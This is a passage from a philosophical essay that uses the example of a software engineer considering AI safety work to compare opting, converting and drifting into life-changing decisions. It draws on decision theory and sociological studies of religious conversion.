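The problem is worst for big decisions, since they involve the largest changes. Suppose Nadia gives her old values a weight of 0.3 if the move would change her slightly and 0.7 if it would change her a lot. If New Person values research at 80 either way, research is worth 68 in the first case and 52 in the second. She should go only if the job won't change her much. Pettigrew's method shows how opting could be rational once someone has supplied the weights. But he allows a range of weights, and if Nadia's range includes weights both above and below 0.5, she could rationally go or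 stay.

### Whether the two lives can be compared

All these sums require Old Person's 60 and New Person's 80 to be on the same scale. Peter Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, doubts that there is such a scale. His example is Simone, who must decide whether to have a child and expects to be happy with her decision either way. Whichever life she chose, she would come to strongly prefer it to the other. Baumann sets her present preferences aside, because he takes her to be deciding on behalf of her future self. She then has to compare two possible selves, each content with a different life, and he thinks there may be no fact about which of them is better off. This problem, unlike Paul's, would remain even if Simone knew everything.

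Baumann argues that how well a person's preferences are satisfied depends on the range of options she has in mind. Suppose we score her worst option at 0 and her best at 1. If she then learns of a better option, the score for her present life might fall from 0.78 to 0.58, although nothing in her life has gone wrong. Simone's two possible selves would have different ranges, so comparing their scores would be like calling someone who came second in the high jump a better athlete than someone who came third in the marathon.

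According to Baumann, measuring happiness instead doesn't solve the problem. The two selves may differ in how happy they can be, how finely they distinguish degrees of happiness, and their standards for a good life. Many people would say that Ludwig Wittgenstein had an unhappy life, but he reportedly called it wonderful at the end.

Pettigrew also rejects scoring everyone's desires from 0 to 1. On that scale, a man who kept imagining worse tortures would have to value lemon ice cream more each time, because it would be further from the bottom. But Pettigrew thinks strength of desire is a real quantity, which usually shows in the risks people will take. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who observed that someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government and study at a university must value education very highly.

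One way to put two selves on the same scale would be to find two outcomes that both of them value equally, such as eating chocolate ice cream and eating lemon sorbet. Pettigrew finds that this doesn't quite work, because a full description of any outcome includes the person's job, and her values about jobs have changed. He thinks a related method does work. Baumann doesn't claim to have proved such comparisons impossible, so the question remains open.

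The difficulty he describes arises when both futures look good, so his argument still allows some comparisons. He says that he would be miserable in the French Foreign Legion and fine if he continued his civilian life, and he needs no precise scale to see which is better. If Nadia had good evidence that she would hate research, she could rationally stay at the bank.

It is also less serious for people who already prefer one of the options. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel when he would enjoy both equally but strongly prefers the romance now. He should read the romance, because his present preference breaks the tie. Baumann avoids this by inviting anyone who objects to suppose that Simone is young and has no preference yet. But Nadia already prefers software, and if there is no fact about which of her future selves would be better off, that preference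 may be a good enough reason to stay.

Sunstein thinks we should ask which choice would make the person's life better, instead of using preferences as the measure. He draws on psychological research about three elements of well-being: pleasure, a sense of purpose, and "psychological richness", meaning varied experiences and perspectives, including ones that change a person's values. He admits that it may be hard to say what welfare consists of, but thinks it is the right question.

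If Sunstein is right, neither Old Person nor New Person can settle what is good for them, and the man who became boring may have been wrong about what would be good for him. This approach works well when all the elements of welfare favor the same choice. A job that would leave Nadia depressed, friendless and bored is bad for her on any sensible view. When the elements conflict, someone has to decide how much each matters, and the answer may change along with the person. Old Person might care most about pleasure and free weekends, and New Person about purpose. Baumann suspects that even a list of objectively good things would have to vary with the person. Including psychological richness also gives Nadia a reason to go, since a change in her values would then count as a benefit, though someone who is happy with her values might reasonably disagree.

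### Whether ultimate commitments can have reasons

In 2006 Ullmann-Margalit also argued that reasons from within a framework can't justify the framework itself, a point already mentioned in connection with picking. This argument would apply even if Nadia knew exactly what she would come to value and could put everything on one scale. In a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, Ullmann-Margalit compared the problem with one in logic, where one can't justify deduction without using deduction. She concluded that people adopt their most basic standards "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

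This argument covers fewer decisions than the one about the rationality base. It concerns ultimate commitments, such as whether to be moral at all, and most career changes don't involve those. If Nadia already cares about preventing serious harm and becomes convinced that AI could cause it, she can justify the move with values she already has. The argument would apply to her only if she came to care about something her old outlook gave her no reason to care about.

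Ben-Menahem denies that people's beliefs form a deductive system, pointing out that nobody can list all their beliefs and that people are often wrong about which of their commitments are fundamental. Axioms can also come into doubt. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines worried mathematicians for centuries, and their attempts to deal with it led to new geometries.

Ben-Menahem's example from ordinary life is a man who enjoys eating meat and has no scruples about it. He learns how much environmental damage cattle farming causes and becomes a vegetarian. Later he leaves his religion because it requires animal sacrifices. He ends up a long way from where he began, but he had a reason for each step. She admits that calling a consequence bad is itself a value judgment, but she sees no reason why people can't make that judgment rationally from within their existing outlook.

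Ben-Menahem discusses Ullmann-Margalit alongside the philosopher Menachem Fisch, who also thinks people can't criticize their deepest standards from within. Fisch's solution is that a challenge from outside can make them ambivalent, and then they can reason about their standards again. Ben-Menahem agrees that outsiders can help, but doesn't think they are necessary. Einstein's path to general relativity began with his own image of a man in free fall, and she knows of no outside challenge that prompted it.

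Even if people can have such reasons, Ben-Menahem's account is less helpful to someone about to opt. People who became disillusioned with communism had seen where it led, whereas Nadia has to decide before she knows how her own choice will turn out. She can look at what happened to others who made the same move, but she will judge it by her present values. She has a reason to stay if it looks bad by those values, but if the others came to care about things that mean nothing to her yet, Ben-Menahem's method does little to help her decide.

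### Reasons that come from commitment

Chang thinks that people can sometimes create reasons for themselves. She calls reasons that don't depend on a person's will "given" reasons. For Nadia, these include the salary, the commute and the good the work might do. Sometimes given reasons don't settle the choice because the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. If two jobs were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better. So if the nonprofit offered Nadia an extra week of vacation and she still couldn't say that its job was better, the two jobs would probably be on a par.

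Chang argues that in that situation Nadia can commit herself to some feature of one option, such as protecting people from harm, and so give herself a new reason to choose it. She may then have most reason to take the contract, although she didn't before. She has also changed who she is, because that feature now counts more for her. Even someone who commits to a beach vacation when a mountain one was on a par becomes, Chang says, a beach person to a small extent.

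On Chang's view, committing to an option gives a person a further reason to choose it, but only when the given reasons don't settle the choice. This answers the objection that people could justify anything by committing to it. If the move would make Nadia seriously ill, committing to it wouldn't make it the right choice. Chang's view differs from the framework argument mainly because given reasons limit what a person may commit to, whereas in the framework argument people adopt their basic standards without any reasons.

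Nadia would create a new reason to do safety research by committing to it, but she can't use that reason to decide whether to commit. Chang accepts that when the options are on a par there is no deciding fact left to find, and thinks it a mistake to keep looking for one. Baumann doesn't reject her account, but he points out that given reasons still leave Simone without an answer. Chang does explain how someone can stand behind a decision that the facts didn't settle. If Nadia commits to the work, she has a reason for doing it that she wouldn't have if she had tossed a coin.

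### From an open question to a leap

In her 1984/85 essay, Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three senses of "rational", from strongest to weakest: optimal (the best choice available), reasonable, and not mad. Her argument was about optimal choice, and she denied that it made opters mad. She also pointed out that nobody can be irrational about something unless there is a rational way of doing it, and her argument cast doubt on whether there is a rational way of opting.

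She left open whether anyone could opt reasonably. Her only suggestion was to break a big decision into smaller, reversible steps, which she considered reasonable wherever possible. But someone who succeeds in this is no longer opting, so the suggestion doesn't show that opting itself can be reasonable.

By 2006 she was less cautious. According to Chang, she held that an opter can only make "a leap of faith", which Chang takes to mean choosing arbitrarily. Ben-Menahem quotes another description of opting from the same essay, "a gamble on one's future self". The two descriptions differ slightly, because a gamble can be reasonable if the odds and stakes are good enough, but someone who leaps in Chang's sense has no reason to prefer either side.

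"Gamble" fits most cases better. Sometimes one option is even optimal. When New Person was equally likely to value research at 80 or at 10, staying in software was the best choice however much weight Nadia gave to each self. If she went anyway, she would be unreasonable by her own figures, though hardly mad. The case is harder if she knows that she would value research at 80 but can find no reason to set *w* above or below one half. She can't show that either choice is optimal, but she can check that people who made the same move are doing well by their own values, and that it wouldn't harm anything she expects to care about either way, such as her health or her parents. If the move passes those checks, taking the contract and staying at the bank would both be reasonable.

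## Converting: a change with no sense of alternatives

Suppose that Nadia converted without ever comparing the nonprofit with the bank. One evening she read about an AI model that had helped its testers plan an attack on a power grid, and by morning she couldn't imagine going back to payment software. If a friend asked why she took the contract, she would say there had been nothing to decide.

Ullmann-Margalit identified two marks of converting. First, converts feel compelled, as if there were no other way. Second, while an opter might still wonder about the option she rejected, a convert typically condemns her old life afterward as wrong or even wicked. Ten years on, Nadia would probably be ashamed of having worked at the bank.

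Condemning the old life seems less essential to converting than having no sense of alternatives. It comes only after the change, and some converts don't do it. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon mentions neo-pagans who say they were always this way, and Muslims who speak of reverting to Islam because they believe everyone is born submitting to God. These people describe a return more than an escape. A nurse who feels she has no choice but to enter a convent might likewise stay grateful for her years at the hospital. It still makes sense to call her a convert, and to treat condemnation as a common result of converting.

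The two marks can also reinforce each other. Once Nadia thinks it was wrong to work at the bank, going back no longer looks like a real option, so her sense of having no choice comes partly from a moral judgment. If that judgment is mistaken, she has more choice than she thinks.

### Why onlookers can't tell

Ullmann-Margalit's test cases were Tolstoy, who left to live as a peasant among peasants, and the Apostles, who gave up their families and possessions to follow Jesus. She suspected that they were all converts, but she had not looked closely at either case. Both marks concern how the person sees the situation, so either case could look like opting from the outside. In Mark's Gospel, Simon and Andrew leave their nets at once, which suggests that they saw nothing to weigh up, but Mark doesn't describe what they were thinking. A diary in which Tolstoy seriously considered staying on his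 estate would be better evidence, and would favor opting.

Pascal's Wager shows how someone might arrive at a religion without a conversion experience. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses at most something finite if God doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that God exists, and *c* the finite value of a believer's life if God doesn't:

EU(believe) = *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *c* = ∞

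However small *p* is, this is more than the finite value of not believing. Philosophers have many objections to the calculation, but it is the same kind that Nadia did for her contract. Ullmann-Margalit took it as an attempt to get people to opt for the Catholic faith.

Pascal knew that calculation alone doesn't make anyone believe in God. He advised those who accepted his wager argument to take holy water and have masses said, and to let belief follow. Someone who takes his advice opts for a way of life in the hope that it will convert her. Nadia could similarly spend a summer among safety researchers in the hope of coming to care as they do. Someone who met her afterwards might take her for a convert without realizing that she had planned the change.

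### Reasons, motives and causes

Ullmann-Margalit also distinguished opting from converting by what produces the change. She used a common philosophical distinction between causes, which operate at the physical level, motives, at the psychological level, and reasons, at the logical level. If a fever left Nadia so shaken that she quit the bank, the fever would be a cause. Loneliness would be a motive, and evidence that AI models were becoming dangerous would be a reason. Opters expect reasons to prevail. In converting, she wrote, causes and motives typically prevail instead, so converting lies outside deliberation and is open to "almost any approach but the cognitive".

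This doesn't follow from her definition, which leaves open what causes the convert's feeling of having no other way. Overwhelming reasons can cause it too. A doctor who sees a clear fracture on an X-ray can't believe that the bone is whole, and nobody would look for a hidden motive. Ullmann-Margalit's "typically" allows for some such cases. Elsewhere in the essay, she mentions the general question of whether a conversion can be rational, and treats Kuhn's question about scientific revolutions as one aspect of it, but she doesn't try to answer it.

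Reasons and motives also work together. Nadia might read a test report only because she is lonely and wants something to discuss with a new acquaintance, but still find good evidence in it. Ben-Menahem imagines a teenager who sees her mother secretly eating on a fast day. The sight is not an argument against the religion, but it may start a train of thought that leads her to give up her faith for good reasons. Knowing what set off a change is therefore not enough to tell whether reasons supported it.

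### Conversion to and from secular creeds

People also convert to things other than religions. Ullmann-Margalit quotes William James, who in "The Varieties of Religious Experience" counted as conversions changes "from moral scrupulosity into freedom and license" and changes that began with love, ambition, greed, revenge or patriotism. The psychologist Edwin Starbuck called conversion away from religion "counter-conversion". Ullmann-Margalit adds conversions to and from communism, and a note in *Big Decisions* refers readers to the memoirs of Whittaker Chambers and Arthur Koestler, who both joined the Communist Party and later broke with it.

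Koestler's account of becoming a communist in 1931 fits the first mark well. He had been reading Feuerbach and Lenin when something clicked, and the whole universe fell into place like a jigsaw puzzle. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, quote his remark that there was now "an answer to every question". A person in that state isn't comparing communism with anything else. But the click came from reading, so it would be odd to say that his thinking played no part, whether or not the books gave him good reasons.

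Chambers, an American who had worked for Soviet intelligence, described a change in the other direction in "Witness" (1952). One morning, while watching his small daughter eat, he noticed how intricate her ear was and thought that chance could not have made it. He pushed the thought away, and only later came to believe that God had first touched him at that moment. Like the mother's secret meal, the ear was a weak argument against the party, especially against its economics. Chambers also had stronger reasons to leave, including Stalin's purges.

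### Friendship before belief

Memoirs come from people who already know how things turned out, but sociologists have sometimes watched conversions as they happened. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied the first American followers of a Korean who called himself the Lord of the Second Advent. They disguised the group's name, but later writers identify it as the Unification Church. Its members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark observed the group mainly from early 1962 to mid-1963, and also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who took an interest but never joined. They counted 21 converts by mid-1963 and had full information on 15 of them.

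Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion, each further reducing the number of possible recruits. In their model, the first six were enough for someone to profess the belief sincerely, but the seventh was also needed for her to devote her life to the group. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll. They drew on the year and a half Snow had spent taking part in the movement, interviews with 15 core members, and a sample of 504 testimonies from its newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail for most of the comparisons.

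| Lofland and Stark's condition | What Snow and Phillips found |
|---|---|
| Lasting and acute tension | Not necessary; some converts discovered their problems only after joining |
| A habit of seeing problems in religious terms | Only 22% clearly had it |
| Seeing oneself as a religious seeker | At most 22% did |
| A turning point around the time of first contact | 72% mentioned an event that might count, but converts usually placed the turning point after joining |
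| A bond with one or more members | Supported; 82% came in through friends or relatives |
| Weak or broken ties outside the group | Not necessary; outside ties sometimes grew stronger |
| Intensive contact with members | Supported |

Both conditions that held up concern other people. Lofland and Stark found that people grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine doubtful or bizarre, and concluded that the final step was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee, who brought the message to America, recalled feeling at one with the group in Korea before she could agree with it intellectually. Lester, a graduate student, had already turned his life over to her when he told an observer that he hadn't entirely reconciled the doctrine with his intellect. A newly married student, whose wife was uncomfortable at the group's gatherings, rushed in one night in tears to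 announce that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it.

These cases support Ullmann-Margalit's claim. Lester committed himself before he was convinced, and the student left before he had changed his mind. In both cases, their attachments to people changed first, and their beliefs later changed to match.

But a friend can influence a person's beliefs in several ways. Snow and Phillips suggest that a bond with a member helps information reach the newcomer, makes the message more credible and adds to the pressure to consider it. Only the pressure is unrelated to reasons to believe the message. People learn much of what they know from others they trust, and Nadia might sensibly take a claim about AI more seriously because it came from a careful former colleague. The 82% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many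 people heard about the movement from a friend and declined. If 90% of invitations had gone to friends and relatives, for example, 82% would mean they were less likely to join than strangers.

Snow and Phillips say that Lofland at first suggested the model was universal. By 1978, according to Breschel's encyclopedia entry on his work, he described it as an example of how to build a model for one particular movement.

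Lofland and Skonovd later described six types of conversion in *Conversion motifs* (1981): intellectual, mystical, experimental, affectional, revivalist and coercive. Lester belongs to the affectional type, in which attachment to members comes first. In the experimental type, people try out a group's way of life and come to believe later, much as Pascal recommended. In the intellectual type, a person reads books or attends lectures on her own, under little social pressure, and believes before she takes part. If such converts exist, a cognitive approach to conversion must have some use, though a list of types doesn't show how common each one is.

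Other researchers have also moved away from the view that outside forces carry converts along. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a newer approach that treats conversion as a gradual, rational process in which people actively search. Rambo (1989) suggests that conversions range from active to passive and from sudden to gradual. In *Becoming believers*, a researcher who attended one group's activities for eighteen months concluded that most of the hard work toward conversion comes before the person has any formal contact with someone trying to convert them. Ullmann-Margalit's claim is probably true of people like Lester, but not of all converts.

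### How converts remember their past

Snow and Machalek argue that converts rebuild their own past to fit their new outlook. The Nichiren Shoshu members Snow got to know described their earlier beliefs as a kind of blindness, and found faults in their earlier lives that they hadn't noticed at the time. Snow and Phillips quote a man who had thought he was a saint before he began chanting, and soon afterward discovered that he had been a rotten person. Snow and Machalek don't think such people are lying. Everyone reinterprets the past in the light of later experience, and converts do so more thoroughly.

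This makes converts unreliable sources on why they converted. In 69% of the testimonies Snow and Phillips examined, people mentioned earlier "spiritual" problems, such as a lack of meaning or direction. They may have converted because of these problems, or converting may have made them see their past this way. We can't tell which from the testimonies, especially as the movement's newspaper printed them partly to attract recruits.

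McKinnon thinks the problem is more basic. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, he argues that anyone telling a story has to begin with a problem and choose events that lead to the ending. Lofland and Stark's sequence of tension, search and turning point may therefore partly reflect how people tell stories. The same person would choose different events from their past for a job application or a divorce petition. This objection is strongest against the early conditions, which rest on life histories, and weaker against the finding about friendship, because the researchers saw some of those friendships form and heard people's doubts at the time.

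McKinnon also points out that the ending of a story tends to look inevitable in hindsight, which is a problem for the first mark of converting. When a convert says she had no choice, she may be reporting how things felt at the time or how they look now that she knows the outcome. If Nadia had spent a week comparing the two jobs but later remembered only the evening with the report, she would sincerely describe a conversion even though she had opted.

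The sense of inevitability can also begin before the decision. Ullmann-Margalit speculated that people find opting so hard to face that they sometimes focus on one option until it looks far more compelling than the rest. Nadia might read about AI risk every night and never open the bank's letter about her promotion. By the end of the month she would feel she had no alternative, partly because she had avoided thinking about the promotion.

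In McKinnon's view, when people leave a movement, their stories of joining it change to fit the new ending, and are neither more nor less true than those of current members. Former members may be inclined to remember pressure, just as current members are inclined to remember insight. Letters and notes written at the time of the conversion would be more useful than either account.

### Whether feeling compelled counts against a change

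There are two reasons to distrust a change that feels compulsory. A person who sees no alternative doesn't compare any, so she will miss a better one. Nadia might do more good by staying at the bank and giving a tenth of her salary to the nonprofit, but this wouldn't occur to her. The feeling is also a poor guide to the truth, because people have felt equally compelled to accept creeds that can't all be true. The world-savers were sure about 1967, and Koestler felt that communism answered every question but later rejected it.

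But people don't generally choose what to believe. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number can't help believing it, and she would be less rational if she could doubt it. If the evidence about AI were that strong, Nadia's inability to doubt it would be to her credit. People can feel compelled to believe something on good or bad grounds, so the feeling alone doesn't show whether a change was rational.

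However, evidence can only compel beliefs, and Nadia feels compelled to act. Even if she were certain that AI might cause serious harm, she could respond in several ways, including donating, campaigning and waiting for a better job. To conclude "I must take this contract", she has to rely on her values as well as that belief.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases in which a person can't bring herself to act otherwise because of what she cares about, and doesn't want to be able to. His best-known example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther was physically able to recant. An addict may also feel unable to do otherwise, but he may hate the desire that drives him, whereas Luther endorsed his refusal. If Nadia's compulsion resembles Luther's, it expresses her values, and it seems wrong to count it as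 a failure of reason.

But a big decision changes a person's values, so the compulsion might come from either the old values or the new ones. Suppose Nadia already cared so much about preventing harm that she couldn't stay at the bank once she knew the facts. Then her old values justify the move, but her core may not have changed, in which case she hasn't converted. Suppose instead that the compulsion comes from values she acquired that evening. That would explain why she can't go back, but it wouldn't show whether she was right to change. Ben-Menahem quotes Fisch as saying that volitional necessities are the basis of a person's reasoning and so "cannot be given reasons", which is close to Ullmann-Margalit's argument about frameworks.

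Many real cases probably fall in between. Snow and Machalek note that James thought peripheral ideas could become the center of a person's energy in conversion. Nadia might always have cared vaguely about the safety of strangers, enough to donate after an earthquake, and then one evening begun to organize her life around it. Her old values would support the direction of the change, though perhaps not its size, so her conversion would be partly justified even if she felt she had no choice.

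### Separating evidence from need and company

It would help to know whether Nadia feels compelled by the evidence, her own needs or the people around her. The tests below are suggestions based on the distinctions above, not an established method.

The most direct test is to ask Nadia what would change her mind. If evidence convinced her, she should be able to describe evidence that would make her less sure, such as several generations of more capable models that were no better at dangerous tasks. The converts Snow and Machalek describe would find this hard, because they explained everything that happened with a single scheme. But someone who has followed Euclid's proof can't say what would refute it either, except a mistake in one of the steps, and an articulate convert can name a condition that she is sure will never arise. Nadia would learn more if she wrote down her answer and reread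 it a year later.

To test for the influence of company, she could ask how her friends came to their views. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the danger is serious, which is a probability of 20%. Five friends then tell her that it is, and the agreement of each friend who has looked into it independently doubles the odds:

1/4 × 2⁵ = 8

The odds are now 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if all five got their opinion from the same lecture, they count as one source, and the odds rise only to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Nadia might feel equally surrounded by agreement in both cases. She could also spend a month away from these friends and see whether the arguments still convince her. A month may be too short, though, since the student who left Lofland and Stark's group kept believing for longer than that.

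Need is harder to detect, because people often don't know what they need. The world-savers stood to gain a lot if they were right, since they expected to rule over the restored earth. One of them liked to say that early converts would be "in on the ground floor of something big". Nadia might gain a sense of purpose, new friends or an escape from a dull job. She could ask whether equally good evidence would persuade her of something less exciting, for example that she would do the most good by staying at the bank and donating. If she would demand much more evidence for that, her needs are probably influencing her. She would then have a reason to check the argument again, but not to reject it, because a welcome conclusion can still be true.

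Nadia could also try to make the case for her old life. When a recruit compared Nichiren Shoshu's recruiting to that of Christians and Hare Krishnas, one member insisted that they weren't the same at all. A convert who rejects every comparison can't find out whether an alternative is better. If Nadia can describe the bank job in terms her former colleagues would accept, and still can't see herself going back, she has at least looked at what she is giving up. If she also passes the other tests, her conversion is reasonable, even though she can't show that it was the best choice.

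Someone who fails these tests may still be right. Lester might have joined a group whose doctrine was true, but he would have been right by luck, because he would probably have joined for Miss Lee's sake even if it had been false.

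## Drifting: a large change made through small decisions

Suppose instead that Nadia got into AI safety without deciding to leave the bank. She joined a reading group because a colleague was going, helped with a weekend project, then dropped a day at the bank to have more time for it. She thought about each decision, but none seemed important to her. A few years later she was doing research full time in another city, and wanted things from life that would have puzzled her at the start.

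According to Ullmann-Margalit, people drift when they make big decisions "conscious of their being decisions but not of their being at any point big". In the awareness table given earlier, they lack only the second belief. They can see only in hindsight that their small decisions added up to a large change.

Her wording covers two different cases. The change may be spread evenly over the steps, with no single big one. Or one step may have caused most of the change, and the person mistook it for a small one. If Nadia's values hardly changed until she moved in with three safety researchers, moving in was a big decision that she mistook for an ordinary one about rent. She could have opted at that point if she had seen how living with them would change her. If the change was spread evenly, she could have opted only by considering the whole series of steps in advance.

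### Marriages, careers and crimes

Ullmann-Margalit took her evidence from *Decision Making* (1977), by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. They cited observational reports of people who entered marriages and careers through a series of small decisions. Each one committed them a little more, and some ended up locked in without ever having made a definite decision. Janis and Mann also cited a study of lawbreakers, many of whom never decided on a life of crime. The book describes this as happening in a "stepwise, drifting fashion", so Ullmann-Margalit may have borrowed the word from it. She added drug addiction as another example. Twenty years later, *Big Decisions* cited the same page of Janis and Mann's book.

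These reports suggest that people can reach important positions by small steps and then find it hard to leave. They don't show that these people's values changed, which drifting also requires. An accountant who slid into the job at twenty and is stuck there at fifty may still want to be a musician as much as he ever did, in which case he hasn't drifted in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. The study of crime may also understate how much offenders decided if it relied on their own accounts, because a burglar has an obvious motive to say that one thing led to another.

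Ullmann-Margalit suggested that Tolstoy's Anna Karenina opts for her affair with Vronsky, whereas the heroine of Theodor Fontane's novel "Effi Briest" drifts into hers. Effi, who is very young and married to a much older official, has a brief affair with a Major Crampas. Years later her husband finds Crampas's letters, kills him in a duel and divorces her. Effi's small steps have large consequences, but it is less clear that they change what she cares about.

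Anna isn't a pure case either. Early in the novel she believes that Vronsky's attentions annoy her. Then he doesn't come to a party, and she realizes from her disappointment that she has been deceiving herself. Until that evening she was closer to drifting. If she opts later, her feelings have already been growing for some time.

### Side bets

In 1960, the sociologist Howard Becker proposed that people become committed to a line of activity by making "side bets", which tie their other interests to continuing it. For example, Nadia could literally bet a friend $5,000 that she will still be in the reading group next year. The money has nothing to do with AI, but she would lose it if she quit.

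Few people make such bets on purpose, and Becker thought that side bets often result simply from taking part in social organizations. Fontaine writes in *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology* that economists in this period treated commitment as a decision to bind oneself, whereas sociologists saw it more as a result of social forces. The sociologists' version fits drifting better. Nadia stakes her friendships on staying in AI safety without deciding to, because she makes friends with the people she sees every day, and after three years most of her friends work in the field.

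Later research on why people stay in their jobs mentions similar ties. *Hooked and Distracted?* includes pension entitlements among the benefits that strengthen this kind of commitment, and *The critical role of job embeddedness* includes links to other people. *Person-Organization Commitment* mentions the status someone earned through her own efforts, which would cover reputation. If Nadia becomes known for careful tests of AI models, her reputation will help her much more at another safety nonprofit than at a bank.

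Tests of Becker's theory have given mixed results. In 1990 Cohen and Lowenberg combined 50 studies and found little support for it. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) reports that they also found severe limitations in the research, including in how it measured commitment. *Side-Bet Theory and the Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* (2004) found more support. It surveyed 202 employees, and all seven kinds of side bet correlated with the kind of commitment that is based on what a person would sacrifice by leaving. But employees who report having a lot to lose would naturally also say that they would give up a lot by leaving. The correlation doesn't show that the ties built up unnoticed, which is what matters for drifting.

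*Life's chances and choices* compares two solicitors, one successful and one not, to examine how people become locked into careers over time. The comparison gave Becker some support, but it also suggested that people stay in them partly because they rationalize past events. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that someone explaining why she stayed may be giving reasons she came up with afterward.

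Side bets can make leaving harder even if a person's values stay the same, as a visa tied to one employer can. Suppose the bank offered Nadia her old job at the salary she would have reached by now, and all her new friends lived nearby. If she would gladly accept, she is locked in but still has her old values. If she would still refuse, her values have probably changed. Friendships can both lock her in and change her values, because her friends give her something to lose and influence what she cares about.

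### Rational steps and an irrational whole

Someone can take a series of sensible steps and end up where she would never have agreed to go. Suppose Nadia passes through five positions and her values shift a little at each. Each row of the table shows how she would score all five positions by the values she holds at one of them.

| Values she holds at | 1. Bank | 2. Bank and reading group | 3. Four days at the bank, one on a safety project | 4. Half-time safety contract | 5. Full-time research in another city |
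|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position 1** | 60 | 62 | 54 | 42 | 25 |
| **Position 2** | 57 | 60 | 62 | 51 | 38 |
| **Position 3** | 50 | 56 | 60 | 63 | 52 |
| **Position 4** | 42 | 49 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| **Position 5** | 35 | 42 | 48 | 55 | 61 |

At the bank, joining the reading group looks slightly better to her than carrying on without it (62 against 60), so she joins. By her next decision her values have shifted, and spending a day a week on the project looks slightly better than staying put (62 against 60). The same thing happens twice more (63 against 60, then 62 against 60). The fifth position is much worse than the first by the values she started with (25 against 60), but much better by the values she ends up with (61 against 35).

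This couldn't happen if her values stayed the same. If the second position is better than the first, the third better than the second, and so on, all by one consistent set of values, then the fifth must be better than the first. But Nadia makes each comparison in a different row. Her four gains of 2, 2, 3 and 2 don't add up to a gain of 9, because no single set of values produced them. By her original values, the moves were worth:

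+2 − 8 − 12 − 17 = −35

Only the first was an improvement. She would have done best to stop at the reading group, but once there she no longer wanted to.

Her mistake, if she made one, was to treat the first step as leading only to the second position. Suppose she had foreseen the next ten years: one year each in positions 2, 3 and 4, and seven in position 5. By her values at the time, those years would be worth on average:

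(62 + 54 + 42 + 7 × 25) / 10 = 33.3

Staying at the bank was worth 60, so joining the group was a good decision on its own but a bad one if it led to everything that followed. A drifter doesn't do this calculation because she doesn't see her decisions as parts of one larger change.

Simone expected to be happy with either decision, and Nadia would probably have been content at the bank too, so Nadia's contentment at position 5 doesn't show that she ended up in the better place. The man who became a boring parent had at least predicted how he would change, whereas Nadia never considered how she would. The problem is clearer with one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, a thief who has come to despise honest work. He may be perfectly satisfied, but few people would conclude that he did well to drift into crime.

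The person's values at the start aren't enough to judge a drift by either. A man who grew up looking down on foreigners might lose the prejudice through years of small dealings with foreign neighbors, and by his original values he would have become worse. On OUPblog, Pettigrew gives a milder reason not to rely on present values alone. He loves Disney World, but it would be odd to pay a lot now for a pass that becomes valid when he is 80, because by then he will probably care much less about it. Unlike Nadia's change, his will come whether or not he buys the pass. To judge her drift as a whole, we would also want to know whether AI is as dangerous as she now believes and whether her work helps reduce the danger, which the table doesn't show.

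### When drifting is self-deception

Ullmann-Margalit thought that some drifters deceive themselves. If an informed observer would say that the situation called for opting, the drifter may be ignoring signs that a step is the first commitment to a large change. She suggested that such drifters escape a big decision by pretending that it is an ordinary one, or a series of ordinary ones. She didn't claim that observers can always see what is happening, and Nadia's friends might be as surprised as she is.

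A drifter who misses what an observer can see need not be deceiving herself, because the observer may know more. Someone who has run the reading group for five years and watched a dozen engineers leave their jobs after joining it has good reason to think that the first meeting matters. Nadia, on her first evening, doesn't know about those engineers and may have had no reason to ask.

By the time she is considering the half-time contract, this excuse is weaker. She has met people who made the same moves, and she can see that every change has gone in one direction. If she still doesn't wonder where she is heading, she is being careless and fails Elster's condition that beliefs must rest on the right amount of evidence. Her carelessness becomes self-deception if she suspects the answer and avoids it, for instance by telling her parents only about the reading group, changing the subject when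 a colleague asks if she is leaving, or never working out how much salary she would lose.

So the charge applies only to some drifters, and only to parts of their journey. It is also easy to make unfairly in hindsight. When Nadia joined the reading group, it was one of several things she did in the evenings, along with a choir and a Spanish class. It looks like the obvious beginning from the fifth position, but at the time she had little reason to expect that the reading group, rather than the choir, would lead to a new career.

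### Learning at each step

Drifting also has an advantage over opting, because a drifter gets to know a new life a little at a time, while an opter has to imagine all of it before living it. By the time Nadia considers working full time in safety research, she has already done it half time. She knows how she copes with months of inconclusive results and whether she likes the people. Paul's worry that nobody can know what a transformative experience will be like applies much less to her than to an engineer who goes there directly from the bank.

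In *Second Order Decisions* (1999), Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein recommend small, reversible steps to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected bad consequences. They mean this as a deliberate strategy, but a drifter may get some of the same benefits by accident. If Nadia had hated the weekend project, she could have dropped it and lost only a few Saturdays.

How far this defends her depends on why her scores changed. Suppose she originally gave full-time research 25 because she expected to work alone in silence, and the project taught her that researchers talk all day. If correcting this mistake alone would have raised the score to 65 by her original values, then the first row of the table was based on a false belief, and she learned something by taking the steps and did well by the standards she began with. If the correction would have raised it only to 35,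 most of the difference came from a change in what she wanted, and she can't call that learning in the same sense.

The same experience often both informs people and changes their values. Nadia spends a year among people who talk about AI over dinner, learns a lot about it, and also stops caring whether she has her weekends free. She then weighs the evidence about the next step using values that the last one changed. Because she doesn't see the steps as a series, she checks whether she likes the project but never asks what the steps have taught her about the whole change, or whether she likes how the project is changing her.

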